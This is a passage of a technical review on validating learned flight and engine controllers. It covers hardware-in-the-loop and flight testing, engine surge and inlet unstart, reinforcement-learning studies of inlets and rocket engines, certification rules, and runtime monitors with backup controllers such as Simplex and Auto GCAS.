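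All these aircraft were small. If the learned controller failed, a pilot or a conventional autopilot could usually take over, or a crash would destroy only a drone. Small aircraft respond faster than large ones, so the same delay reduces their phase margin more. These flights did not test the slower actuators and more flexible structures of large aircraft.

### From the target computer to flight

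Engineers collect physical evidence in stages, so that each new piece of hardware brings a limited number of unknowns.

Engineers first run the software on the computer that will fly. They feed the same recorded inputs to the original network and the installed version, compare the outputs, and measure the longest time that any step takes. *AirGym* (2025) made a similar comparison between its simulator's version of the PX4 autopilot's control code and the original. On 4,096 inputs, the attitude commands differed by at most about two millionths of a radian per second. The paper also ran part of the code through 4,096 consecutive steps to check that errors did not build up. A network with memory needs this second kind of test because a rounding error in one step carries over to the next.

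Timing matters more for larger networks. A standard LSTM layer with six inputs and 64 units has about 18,000 parameters, nearly four times as many as the feedforward network described at the start. A modern processor can easily evaluate it 100 times a second, but Neumark warns that the computers installed on the Citation may not reach the desired rate.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real flight computer, and sometimes real actuators, to a simulated aircraft. Neumark recommends this as the next step for the Citation controller. The test exposes late or missing data, reversed signs, mismatched units and delays in the wiring, but not errors in the aerodynamics, because the aircraft is still simulated. An actuator on a bench may also move faster than it would against the airflow. Neumark's feedforward policy oscillated when the elevator was faster than in training, so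 a bench test needs realistic loads on the actuator.

Taxi tests add the real sensors, engine vibration and electrical interference. Engineers learn little from them about control in flight, because the control surfaces produce about a ninth as much force at 30 metres per second as at 90. For small drones and aircraft that take off vertically, engineers can use a tether to limit the damage from a loss of control, but the tether pulls on the aircraft and can hide an instability.

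Flight is the first test of the controller on the aircraft's full dynamics. Bøhn and colleagues engaged the policy only in the air, leaving take-off and landing to the pilot and the existing autopilot, and gave the pilot a switch to take back control at any time. Before flying an online-adaptive controller on the Citation, the Delft team completed software and hardware-in-the-loop tests.

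## Engine and inlet controllers in simulation, rigs and wind tunnels

Engines and inlets are harder to simulate than an aircraft's motion, and some of their failures develop in milliseconds. Most learned controllers for engines and inlets have run only in simulation, but a few have controlled small thrusters, a complete rocket engine and the airflow in a wind tunnel.

### What must not happen in an engine

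Compressor blades are small wings that drive air towards higher pressure. If the airflow falls too low for the shaft speed, air meets the blades at too steep an angle and they stall. The compressor may then fail to hold back the high-pressure air behind it, which bursts forwards through the blades. During this event, called surge, the flow can reverse and recover several times a second, causing loud bangs and heavy loads on the blades.

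Engineers measure the distance from surge as a margin,

surge margin = (PRₛ − PR)/PR

where PR is the compressor's current pressure ratio and PRₛ is the ratio at which it would surge with the same airflow. An engine running at a ratio of 20 with surge at 24 has a margin of 20%. If the controller adds fuel quickly, pressure in the combustor rises before the shaft can speed up. A rise in the ratio to 22 cuts the margin to 9%. If uneven inlet flow also lowers the surge point to 23, less than 5% remains.

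Too much fuel can also overspeed the shaft or overheat the turbine. The stress in a spinning disc grows with the square of its speed, so a 10% overspeed raises the stress by 21%. If the disc bursts, its fragments can pass through the engine casing. Overheating shortens the life of the turbine blades and can eventually destroy them. Too little fuel can cause a flame-out, which is most likely when the pilot closes the throttle quickly at high altitude and the fuel flow falls faster than the airflow.

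### What must not happen in an inlet

In many supersonic inlets, the last shock sits just behind the throat, the narrowest point of the duct. Rising pressure from the engine pushes the shock forwards. Once it passes the throat, it is unstable and moves out of the inlet. A sudden throttle cut or a drop in flight speed can cause this.

An unstarted inlet may not restart when the cause is removed. The shock standing in front of it reduces the air's total pressure, so less air can pass through the throat. The Kantrowitz limit is the narrowest throat that still allows the inlet to restart without help. At Mach 5, a simple one-dimensional calculation gives a limit of about 65% of the cross-sectional area where internal compression begins. An inlet with a narrower throat can run normally but needs help to restart, for example from movable walls or bypass doors.

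Buzz is an oscillation of the shock in front of the inlet. It can begin when the engine takes much less air than the inlet captures. Air spills around the lip, the duct empties and refills, and the shock moves back and forth, often many times a second.

Uneven flow is harder to notice because the inlet keeps working. A common measure of it, DC60, is the average total pressure at the compressor face minus the average in the worst 60-degree sector, all divided by the average dynamic pressure. Each blade comes closer to stall as it passes through that sector, once per turn.

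### Min-max selection

A conventional engine controller sets the fuel flow W by selecting among its regulators' demands:

W = max(W_floor, min(W_thrust, W_accel, W_speed, W_temp))

W_thrust is the fuel flow that would deliver the selected thrust. The next three are the highest flows that the surge, shaft-speed and temperature limits allow, and W_floor is the lowest flow that keeps the flame alight. If W_thrust is 1.20 kilograms per second and the surge, shaft-speed and temperature limits are 0.95, 1.30 and 1.05, the engine gets 0.95, the lowest of the four. No sensor measures surge margin directly, so the surge limit, W_accel, usually comes from a schedule that caps the ratio of fuel flow to compressor exit pressure at each shaft speed.

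A learned policy could supply W_thrust and leave the other terms unchanged, which would keep conventional limiters between the network and the fuel valve. Some hazards would remain, because the selector passes on any oscillation in the policy's output that stays below the limits. The limiters also act only on fuel, so a policy that moves the compressor's adjustable vanes needs separate limits.

Switching between regulators causes another difficulty. While the surge limiter holds the fuel at 0.95, a policy with memory receives a thrust error that its commands do not reduce, and it may command far too much fuel when the limiter releases control. To prevent this, engineers can give the policy the actual fuel flow as an input and include the selector in training. They could instead put the limits in the reward and omit the selector, but a penalty in training does not guarantee that the engine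 stays within a limit.

### A simulated inlet at Mach 5

Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *Hypersonic Flow Control*, trained policies to prevent unstart in a simulated two-dimensional inlet at Mach 5. Two ramps compress the incoming air, which then passes through an isolator, a duct in which a series of shocks slows the flow before combustion. A restriction at the exit stands in for pressure from the combustor. Its size is the throttling ratio,

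TR = (1 − Aₜ/Aᵢ) × 100%

where Aₜ is the exit area and Aᵢ the area of the isolator. At a ratio of 40%, the exit is 60% as large as the isolator. Without control, the inlet unstarts after about 3 milliseconds at 34% and in less than 1 millisecond at 50%.

The policy receives wall pressures from 100 points and issues new commands every 20 microseconds. It sets the flow and angle of small jets that blow air along the second ramp, and the strength of suction at two places in the isolator. Blowing speeds up the slow air near the wall, and suction removes some of it, so the isolator can withstand more back pressure. However, less air reaches the combustor, which reduces the available thrust.

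The reward is

r = −‖(p − p_b)/p_b‖² − 0.005·(P/P_max)² − 0.05·|ΔQ|/(Q_max·Δt)

where p is the set of measured pressures and p_b the set for an unthrottled inlet. P is the power of the jets, ΔQ is the change in their total mass flow since the last step and Δt is the length of a step. The last term penalises rapid changes, much as the smoothing methods for flight controllers do.

Mondal and Jagtap compared soft actor-critic (SAC) with TD3. They then tested SAC policies, trained only at 40%, in other conditions without retraining.

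| Policy | Test condition | Sensors | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, trained at each ratio | 30, 34 and 40% | 100 | None | No spillage |
| TD3, trained at each ratio | 30, 34 and 40% | 100 | None | Brief unstart at 30 and 40%, then recovery |
| SAC, trained at 40% | 30 and 50% | 100 | None | No unstart; steady airflow |
| SAC, trained at 40% | 30 and 50% | 100 | 5 and 10% | No unstart; oscillations grew with noise |
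| SAC, trained at 40% | 40% | 15 | None | No unstart; rapid pressure oscillations |
| SAC, trained at 40% | 30 and 50% | 15 | 10% | No unstart; smoother airflow than with 100 sensors |
| SAC, trained at 40% | 50%, at two and three times the training Reynolds number | 15 | 10% | No unstart; strong pressure oscillations |

The Reynolds number is a measure of the air's momentum relative to its viscosity. It affects the thickness of the slow layer of air near the wall and where that layer separates from the wall. Training used a Reynolds number of 5 million per metre.

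The tests at 50% are the most impressive, because the back pressure was well above the training value and the uncontrolled inlet failed almost at once. However, with 100 sensors and 10% noise at this ratio, the airflow leaving the isolator swung widely, and an engine's combustor would have to burn steadily in it. The noise was also random at every reading, so the tests did not include the consistent error that a drifting or stuck sensor gives the policy. The paper's discussion attributes some of the policy's robustness to the noise added during training, but its methods describe noise only in the tests.

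Mondal and Jagtap chose the 15 sensor locations, mostly near the isolator exit, that best captured the main pressure patterns in an uncontrolled run. They suggest that the 15-sensor policy was smoother under noise because fewer noisy inputs reached the network. That is doubtful as a general rule, since a policy can average out independent errors across many sensors. The two policies were trained separately, so the one with 100 inputs may have learned a steeper response.

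Mondal and Jagtap trained their controller on a fifth-order version of the flow solver, because the fourth-order version predicted the wrong unstart time while the fifth-, sixth- and seventh-order versions agreed closely. The simulation is detailed but two-dimensional, so it has no side walls or corners, where flow in a real inlet often separates, and it cannot reproduce three-dimensional turbulence. Every test also used the same geometry, Mach number and angle of the oncoming air. The action records cover 10 milliseconds, in which the air travels about 10 metres.

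The study has no conventional baseline. Mondal and Jagtap argue that a comparison would not be meaningful because classical controllers either need too much computation or cannot cope with such nonlinear flow. This is unconvincing because constant blowing and suction, an obvious alternative, needs no model or computation. In several tests the successful policies kept their commands within narrow ranges, so fixed settings might also have kept the inlet started. Without a test of fixed settings, it is unclear how much of the result comes from feedback and how much from the jets alone.

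### Could it run in real time?

Mondal and Jagtap describe their policies as suitable for real-time use, but they did not test them physically. The whole response must finish within the few milliseconds before unstart, or within less than one millisecond at a throttling ratio of 50%.

Computing the commands fast enough is probably the easiest part. A network with 15 inputs, two layers of 256 units and four outputs needs about 70,000 multiplications per command. Finishing them in 20 microseconds takes 3.5 billion multiplications a second, which the programmable chips that the paper proposes can do.

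Sensing and actuation are harder. A pressure signal takes about 0.3 milliseconds, or 15 control steps, to travel through a 10-centimetre tube from a hole in the wall to a sensor. Sensors mounted flush with the wall avoid this delay but have to withstand the heat of Mach 5 flow. The jets also need valves, many of which take a millisecond or more to open, even fast ones. The paper's main text describes neither valve lag nor sensor delay.

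According to the phase-lag formula, a total delay of 0.5 milliseconds uses up a 45-degree phase margin at 250 Hz. A loop with its crossover at that frequency responds in roughly 0.6 milliseconds, which leaves little or no spare time at a ratio of 50%. Engineers could gain time by leaving the suction on whenever unstart is likely, which would lose some thrust, or by acting on a throttle command before the pressure rises. Training the policy with realistic delays, the usual remedy for the simulation gap, would show whether it still works.

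### Separated flow in a wind tunnel

Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, trained a policy on the physical flow, without a simulator. Air moving at 20 metres per second separated from the surface of a ramp that sloped away at 20 degrees. Rising pressure along the wall caused the separation, as it does in curved inlets, but the rig had no engine or compressor face.

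The policy read one sensor, which detects whether air at the wall is moving forwards or backwards. Every 6 milliseconds it opened or closed the valves of three air jets together. The Mach 5 inlet unstarted in less time than one of these steps at a ratio of 34%. The reward was +1 for forward flow and −1 for reverse flow.

Two agents differed in how they valued an action. One used all the rewards from the rest of the 6-second episode, with later ones discounted. The other used only the next four rewards, covering 24 milliseconds, which is about the time the flow takes to respond. The agent using four rewards settled within 20 episodes, or two minutes of flow, while the other was still changing how often it opened the valves after 500 episodes, or 50 minutes.

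The fairest baseline was a fixed pattern of pulses that needed no sensor. With the valves open half the time, a common choice, the flow at the sensor moved forwards about 40% of the time. An optimised pattern, with the valves open 12.5% of the time, raised this to about 51%. The paper's summary gives about 53% for the learned policy, but its direct comparison shows a lead of only about one percentage point. Closer to the jets, the fixed pattern did better than the learned policy. Avdiiv and colleagues suggest that the policy sometimes left the valves closed long enough for the flow there to separate again. The reward depended on one sensor, so training did not penalise the policy for this.

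The policy's randomness is a problem for certification. The network outputs a probability of opening the valves, and the computer decides whether to open them by a random draw. In the last training episode, the settled agent gave a probability below one half in 90% of the conditions it met. Engineers cannot make the policy repeatable by always choosing the likelier action, because the valves would then stay closed almost all the time. They would have to fix the random sequence or train a different kind of policy, and then repeat the tests.

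The experiment shows that a policy can learn useful flow control within minutes in real, turbulent air. It also shows that a simple open-loop baseline can be strong, so the lack of one in the Mach 5 study matters.

### HydroGym

Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* that studies of flow control use different sensors, actuators, simulations and tests, which makes them hard to compare. Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025) present HydroGym, a shared set of more than 60 simulated flows meant to solve this problem, in *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics*, which later appeared in Nature. The set includes flows involving cylinders, cavities, wings and nozzles with shocks. Training the baseline policies took more than 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

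The most relevant result for assurance comes from Lagemann and colleagues, who trained policies to reduce friction in a simulated plain turbulent channel, then used them without retraining on a simulated wing section at a Reynolds number of 200,000. Friction fell by 38% in the controlled region and total drag by 11%, more than with two established methods. The transfer probably worked because turbulence very close to a wall behaves similarly in both flows. Exploring control strategies in the channel takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computing time needed on the wing.

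Policies transferred to a new shape or a higher Reynolds number did not always work well immediately, but with further training they reached their best performance in about half the usual number of episodes. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a policy proven on one inlet will work on another.

HydroGym's simulated flows are still far from those in a flight inlet. Its external flows reach a Reynolds number of 400,000, whereas many industrial flows are between 10 and 100 million. Lagemann and colleagues estimate that each training run on a full aircraft would need more than 500 graphics processors and 50 terabytes of memory. They also acknowledge that the current flows barely cover strong pressure gradients, separation and reattachment, which are central to inlet control. Tests on physical flows have not yet been done.

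### Rocket engines

Much of the physical evidence on learned engine control comes from rocket engines, especially from work at DLR. A rocket engine shares many control problems with a turbofan because it has pumps, valves, temperature limits and variables that affect one another. But it has no inlet or air compressor, so it cannot surge in the way a turbofan does.

DLR started with a deliberately simple rig, a small thrust chamber that used nitrogen without combustion. In *Experimental and Simulative Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Based Cold Gas Thrust*, Hörger, Werling and colleagues (2024) used a policy to control the pressure in the chamber. The policy adjusted a valve ten times a second, and the valve took about 0.3 seconds to react and another 2 seconds to open fully. They trained the policy in a simulator with varied valve speeds and pipe lengths.

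In simulation, the steady error was about 0.01 bar. In 142 steady tests on the rig, the error stayed within 0.2 bar wherever the target was physically achievable, and the pressure settled about as fast as the valve allowed. When the target kept changing, the root-mean-square error was 0.36 bar in simulation and 1.15 bar on the rig, where the pressure also overshot and fluctuated more. Pressure on the rig fell more slowly than it rose, which the simulation had not predicted. Hörger and colleagues suspect the valve or another part of the rig but could not determine the cause. They did not compare the policy with a conventional controller.

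The simulations revealed a more dangerous fault. When the target was higher than the rig could reach, the policy held the valve at its 10% minimum instead of opening it fully. An aircraft engine that did this would drop towards idle when the pilot asked for slightly more thrust than it could produce. Hörger and colleagues attribute the fault to the reward, which is the same for every error of 2 bar or more and also penalises valve movement. The training targets may have contributed. They never exceeded a tenth of the supply pressure, which with a 60-bar supply is about the highest pressure the chamber can reach, so the policy was rarely trained on targets it could not reach.

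They also ran 5,000 simulations with random variations, using only targets that were achievable under normal conditions. The total reward was negative in 331 of them, or 6.6%. These failures occurred at the edge of the achievable region, where a small change in pipe resistance or temperature can make the target unachievable. Every test programme should therefore include a demand just beyond the engine's capability.

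In *Machine Learning Based Combustion Chamber Pressure and Mixture Ratio Controller*, Hörger, Dresia and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller on a 22-newton thruster burning nitrous oxide and ethane. They report steady-state errors below 0.5 bar in chamber pressure and below 1 in the ratio of oxidiser to fuel. The policy followed changing targets almost exactly in simulation, but the physical thruster deviated from them and fluctuated.

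DLR's largest test engine is LUMEN, which burns liquid oxygen and liquefied natural gas and produces about 25 kilonewtons of thrust. Heat from the combustion chamber drives its turbines. *Nonlinear Control of an Expander-Bleed Rocket Engine using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes early simulations in which a policy used up to six valves to move the engine between chamber pressures of 40 and 80 bar. *Machine Learning Methods for the Design and Operation of Liquid Rocket Engines* (2021) reports that the learned controller reached its targets much faster than a fixed sequence that moved the valves over half a second. The fixed sequence is a weak baseline because it has no feedback. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Transient Control of Liquid Rocket* describes a harder comparison, in which a policy outperformed carefully tuned conventional controllers during the simulated start-up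 of another type of engine.

Physical tests of the LUMEN rocket engine began with its parts. In tests on the turbopump, a learned controller held the oxygen pump's outlet pressure and flow to within 2% (Dresia, Adler and colleagues, 2023, *Rocket Engine Control with Neural Networks*). The complete engine was first fired in 2024 (Traudt, Armbruster and colleagues, 2024, *LUMEN*). In a later campaign, a neural network regulated the engine. Hardi, Traudt and colleagues (2025, *Recent improvements in the LUMEN test bed for oxygen-methane rocket engine technologies*) call this a world first for an engine with cryogenic propellants.

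*Rocket Engine Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dresia, 2025) reports that a policy trained in simulation controlled several variables at once with an average error of 1.3%. This is the best physical evidence so far that such a policy can run a complex engine. It is stronger evidence of accuracy than of safety, because a turbine can overheat during a brief temperature peak that hardly changes the average error.

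DLR's more recent work addresses some of the remaining risks. Matanza, Bareiss and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Training-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Based Control Approach for the LUMEN Engine*, warn that training can be unstable even with two valves and two targets, and may produce policies that break safety limits. They propose starting training in easy operating conditions and gradually widening the range. *Development of a Benchmark for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control of Liquid* uses data from LUMEN's firings to test how policies cope with faults and modelling errors. Dauer, Dresia and colleagues (2025), in *How to Guarantee Safety for Neural Network based Rocket Engine Controllers*, try to detect when the engine is in conditions unlike those in training, which a runtime monitor would need to do.

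### What a tunnel or test cell leaves out

A rig does not reproduce every condition that a controller will meet in flight. One difference is the Reynolds number, ρVL/μ, where ρ is air density, V is speed, L is length and μ is viscosity. It is about 450,000 for the wind-tunnel ramp and about 18 million, based on flight speed, for a 3-metre inlet duct on an airliner cruising at 11,000 metres. Flow that separates in the tunnel may stay attached in flight, or separate somewhere else, so a sensor placed for the tunnel may be in the wrong position on the aircraft.

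Air in a tunnel or test cell is also smoother than air in flight. Crosswinds, gusts, another aircraft's wake and slow air from the fuselage can reach a real inlet. Engineers often place screens in front of an engine to make the flow uneven, but the pattern from a fixed screen stays the same, while a policy has to handle patterns that change within a fraction of a second. The walls of supersonic tunnels also generate noise, which can change where the flow near a model becomes turbulent.

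At 11,000 metres, air density is about 30% of its sea-level value, so an engine accelerates more slowly and its flame goes out more easily. An altitude test cell can reproduce the low pressure and temperature, but each hour of testing is expensive, and the tests cover far fewer conditions than occur in service.

An engine also changes as it ages. Worn seals and eroded blades reduce the surge margin and make the engine burn more fuel for the same thrust, so it runs hotter. A policy tested on a new engine may be too aggressive for an old one. Even a new test engine can differ from a flight engine. According to DLR's *LUMEN (Liquid Upper Stage Demonstrator Engine)*, engineers designed LUMEN for the test bench, without limits on weight or space.

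A rig usually holds the engine or inlet still. On a supersonic aircraft, an unstart on one side turns the nose, so air reaches the other inlet at an angle and that inlet may unstart too. Testing this sequence on the ground requires a simulation that links both inlets, both engines and the flight controls.

### Engine control rules

US rules classify aircraft engine failures by their effect on the engine, separately from the aircraft-level categories described earlier. The safety analysis rule, 14 CFR 33.75, sets the following rates.

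| Engine effect | Examples | Rate per engine flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Debris through the casing, uncontrolled fire, inability to shut the engine down | Extremely remote: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Major | Effects between hazardous and minor | Remote: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Minor | Loss of thrust with no other consequence | No figure |

Because nobody can prove such low rates absolutely, the rule allows an applicant to show instead that no individual failure causes a hazardous effect more often than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and to rely partly on engineering judgement and experience. EASA's CS-E 510 sets similar limits, below 10⁻⁷ for hazardous effects and below 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

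14 CFR 33.28 is the US rule for engine control systems, and CS-E 50 is its European counterpart. Under the US rule, the system must work throughout the declared operating range without unacceptable thrust oscillations. No single failure of a control component may cause a hazardous engine effect. If a fault switches the system to another mode or a backup, the engine must not surge or exceed its limits during the switch. The rule also requires protection against dangerous rotor speeds. A separate overspeed cut-off would remain useful whatever policy sets the fuel flow.

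Both authorities also limit how often the pilot may lose control of thrust. Their guidance for turbine engines on large aeroplanes sets the limit at about 10 events per million engine hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 300,000 failure-free hours to support that rate with 95% confidence. One engine running continuously would take 34 years. A fast simulator could easily cover those hours, but it would have to be accurate enough for them to count as evidence. For software errors, 33.28 requires an approved development method suited to how critical the function is, which raises the traceability problem again.

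Using the same learned controller on every engine also changes the risk calculation for the whole aircraft. If each of two engines loses thrust control once in 100,000 hours, and the faults are independent, the probability that both lose it in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. If both run the same network and the same icing condition causes it to fail, they lose thrust control together at a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100,000 times as often. Classifying lost thrust as minor at the engine level therefore provides little assurance about an aircraft whose engines all run the same network.

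## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Tests and proofs made before flight always leave some of a learned controller's behaviour unchecked. Runtime assurance limits the harm this behaviour can do. A monitor checks the unproven controller during operation and switches to a trusted backup before the aircraft crosses a safety limit.

### The Simplex arrangement

The usual design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The learned controller is normally in control, and the backup is a simpler controller that engineers can verify by established methods. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the actuators.

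Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proved correct. A simple check tests whether the fast program's output is in order, and the slow program takes over if the output is wrong or late, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does. In control, a monitor often cannot check whether a single command is correct, so it checks whether the backup could still recover the aircraft after the command.

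Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller was new and complex, and its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Sha writes that while the normal controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller is stable.

This arrangement partly avoids the traceability problem. The monitor, switch and backup need the development assurance level required for the worst failure, but they are conventional code. The learned controller can have a lower level. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

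A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers write into it. If a policy shakes the elevator but keeps the pitch angle within bounds, a monitor that checks only pitch angle will not trigger, so smoothness needs a separate limit.

### When the monitor must act

The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still recover the aircraft, which may no longer be possible even when the aircraft is within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues compare this situation to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time.

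Suppose the pitch angle must not exceed 10 degrees. The monitor can leave the learned controller in command as long as

θ + q·τ + q²/(2a) < 10

where θ is the pitch angle, q is the pitch rate, τ is the delay before the backup takes effect and a is the deceleration that the backup can produce. With a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the nose rises 1 degree before the backup takes effect. At 10 degrees per second squared, it rises another 5²/20 = 1.25 degrees while stopping. The total is 2.25 degrees, so the monitor must act by 7.75.

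The next table shows what happens when one assumption is wrong.

| Situation | Rise during delay | Rise while stopping | Monitor must act by | Peak if it acts at 7.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.00 | 1.25 | 7.75 | 10.00 |
| Delay is 0.4 seconds | 2.00 | 1.25 | 6.75 | 11.00 |
| Learned controller speeds up the rotation during the delay, by 10 degrees per second squared | 1.20 | 2.45 | 6.35 | 11.40 |
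| Backup has 30% of its expected deceleration | 1.00 | 4.17 | 4.83 | 12.92 |

If the delay is twice as long as assumed, the aircraft goes 1 degree past its limit. The delay is easy to underestimate because it includes sensing, computing, switching and moving the elevator.

Engineers could protect against all these errors by setting a much lower threshold, but the monitor would then interrupt many safe manoeuvres. A threshold of 4.83 degrees at this pitch rate would rule out more than half the permitted range.

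The safe region for a complete aircraft rarely has such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate the region before flight, which often gives an overcautious boundary, or have the flight computer simulate the backup controller's recovery from the current state at each check. Hobbs and colleagues favour simulation in flight for complex systems, but note that its predictions can become less accurate for longer recoveries.

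### Clipping, correction and blending

Clipping limits the size of the learned controller's command, as the fuel limits in a conventional engine controller do, whereas switching replaces the command completely. Clipping works well when the protected quantity closely follows the command, but small commands can still add up, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. It chooses the command u that

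minimises |u − u_L|² subject to dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where u_L is the learned controller's command, and B and α are the barrier function and increasing function introduced for proofs. For a simple case, let the command be a pitch rate and take B = 10 − θ and α(B) = B. The condition becomes u ≤ 10 − θ. At a pitch angle of 8 degrees, the filter reduces a command of 5 degrees per second to 2 and leaves a command of 1 unchanged.

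Solving this problem at every step can be slow for an aircraft model with many variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two controllers' commands instead:

u = (1 − λ)·u_L + λ·u_b, with λ = exp(−β·h)

Here u_b is the backup's command, h is the smallest safety margin predicted during a recovery, and β sets how early the backup begins to act. If β is 1 per degree of margin, the backup contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3 degrees, 37% at 1 degree and all of it at zero.

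The method was tested in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot took the place of the learned controller and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the system clipped the pilot's g-force commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

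The small overshoot is informative because none should occur under the model used for the guarantee. That model treats the aircraft as a point mass, ignores wind and assumes an angle of attack of zero, so a filter based on it cannot protect against a stall. The flights are still strong evidence that a filter can restrain a hostile input on a full-size aircraft without taking over abruptly. They do not show how the filter would interact with a learned policy, which might respond to each correction by issuing stronger commands.

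### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose the learned controller needs rescue once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor, switch and backup together fail once in 100,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the rate of unrescued failures is

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁵ per demand = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If a learned controller needs a rescue at most once in 10,000 hours, and the backup controller fails in at most one of 100,000 rescues, the two together fail at most once in a billion hours, which is the limit for catastrophic failures. Each rate can be tested separately. By the rule of three, the first needs 30,000 hours without a rescue and the second needs 300,000 rescues without a failure, whereas testing the combined system directly would need three billion hours without a failure. A fast simulator could produce both, but the simulated rescues must start from the states in which the learned controller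 would really hand over.

A monitor can miss a dangerous failure if it shares a sensor with the learned controller. Suppose one angle-of-attack sensor feeds both, and it sticks at a low reading once in a million hours. The controller keeps raising the nose to reach the commanded angle, while the monitor receives a safe reading and does nothing. This fault alone causes a loss rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 1,000 times the target, even though it accounts for only 1% of the occasions when the backup is needed. Even a perfect backup would not help, because the monitor never switches to it. The design would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

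Separate sensors help, but the same ice can block several of them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces shared failures. For example, the monitor could estimate the angle of attack from airspeed and acceleration and compare the estimate with the sensor's reading.

Difficult weather can also make both controllers more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose a tenth of the backup's takeovers occur in severe turbulence, where it fails once in 1,000 takeovers. Those cases contribute 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, ten times the target. Engineers therefore need the backup's failure rate in the conditions where the learned controller fails, which may be much higher than its average rate.

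### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reports two more rescues of unconscious F-16 pilots over Nevada in 2020.

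The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of those deaths.

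Needless activations are a serious problem for a ground collision avoidance system, because a pilot who is pulled out of safe low-level manoeuvres has a reason to switch it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reports that changes since 2010 to the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance activations. The number of saves does not measure how often needless activations still occur.

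Auto GCAS shows that an automatic takeover can save lives in service, but not that it can achieve the reliability assumed in the probability sum. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successful rescues would give a 95% upper bound of about 22% on its failure probability. The laboratory's own figure of 98% means that one accident in 50 is not prevented, compared with the one failed rescue in 100,000 assumed in the sum. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor for an inner control loop, because the aircraft is undamaged and the system usually has seconds to act.

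### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM first published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, was written for uncrewed aircraft but may also suit parts of crewed ones. It covers any "complex function", such as a neural network, that was developed without accepted aviation methods.

The standard adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backup. The input manager rejects invalid data and checks that measurements agree with one another. For instance, a stuck angle-of-attack reading may conflict with the measured acceleration. All four parts must have the assurance level that the safety assessment requires.

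The standard sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. After a trigger, the aircraft may return to normal operation, remain safely under the backup's control or cross the outer boundary. Designers must also work out where the protection applies, which is only in conditions where some monitor can detect the problem and some backup can deal with it. If the monitor works from 100 to 300 knots and the only backup works from 150 to 350, the protected range is 150 to 300 knots.

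The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The rules on needless activations are weaker, since ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the figure to the specification of the wider system. It also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor main function. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the earlier edition of the ASTM standard to a learned component. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding design must keep this from affecting safety.

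### NASA's certification study

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study for NASA, compares runtime assurance with conventional development for a hypothetical electric air taxi. The aircraft takes off vertically with a pilot and four passengers, and a single integrated system controls its flight and propulsion. An automatic landing function developed to a low assurance level flies the approach, while a monitor and backup developed to a high level can stop the aircraft in a hover.

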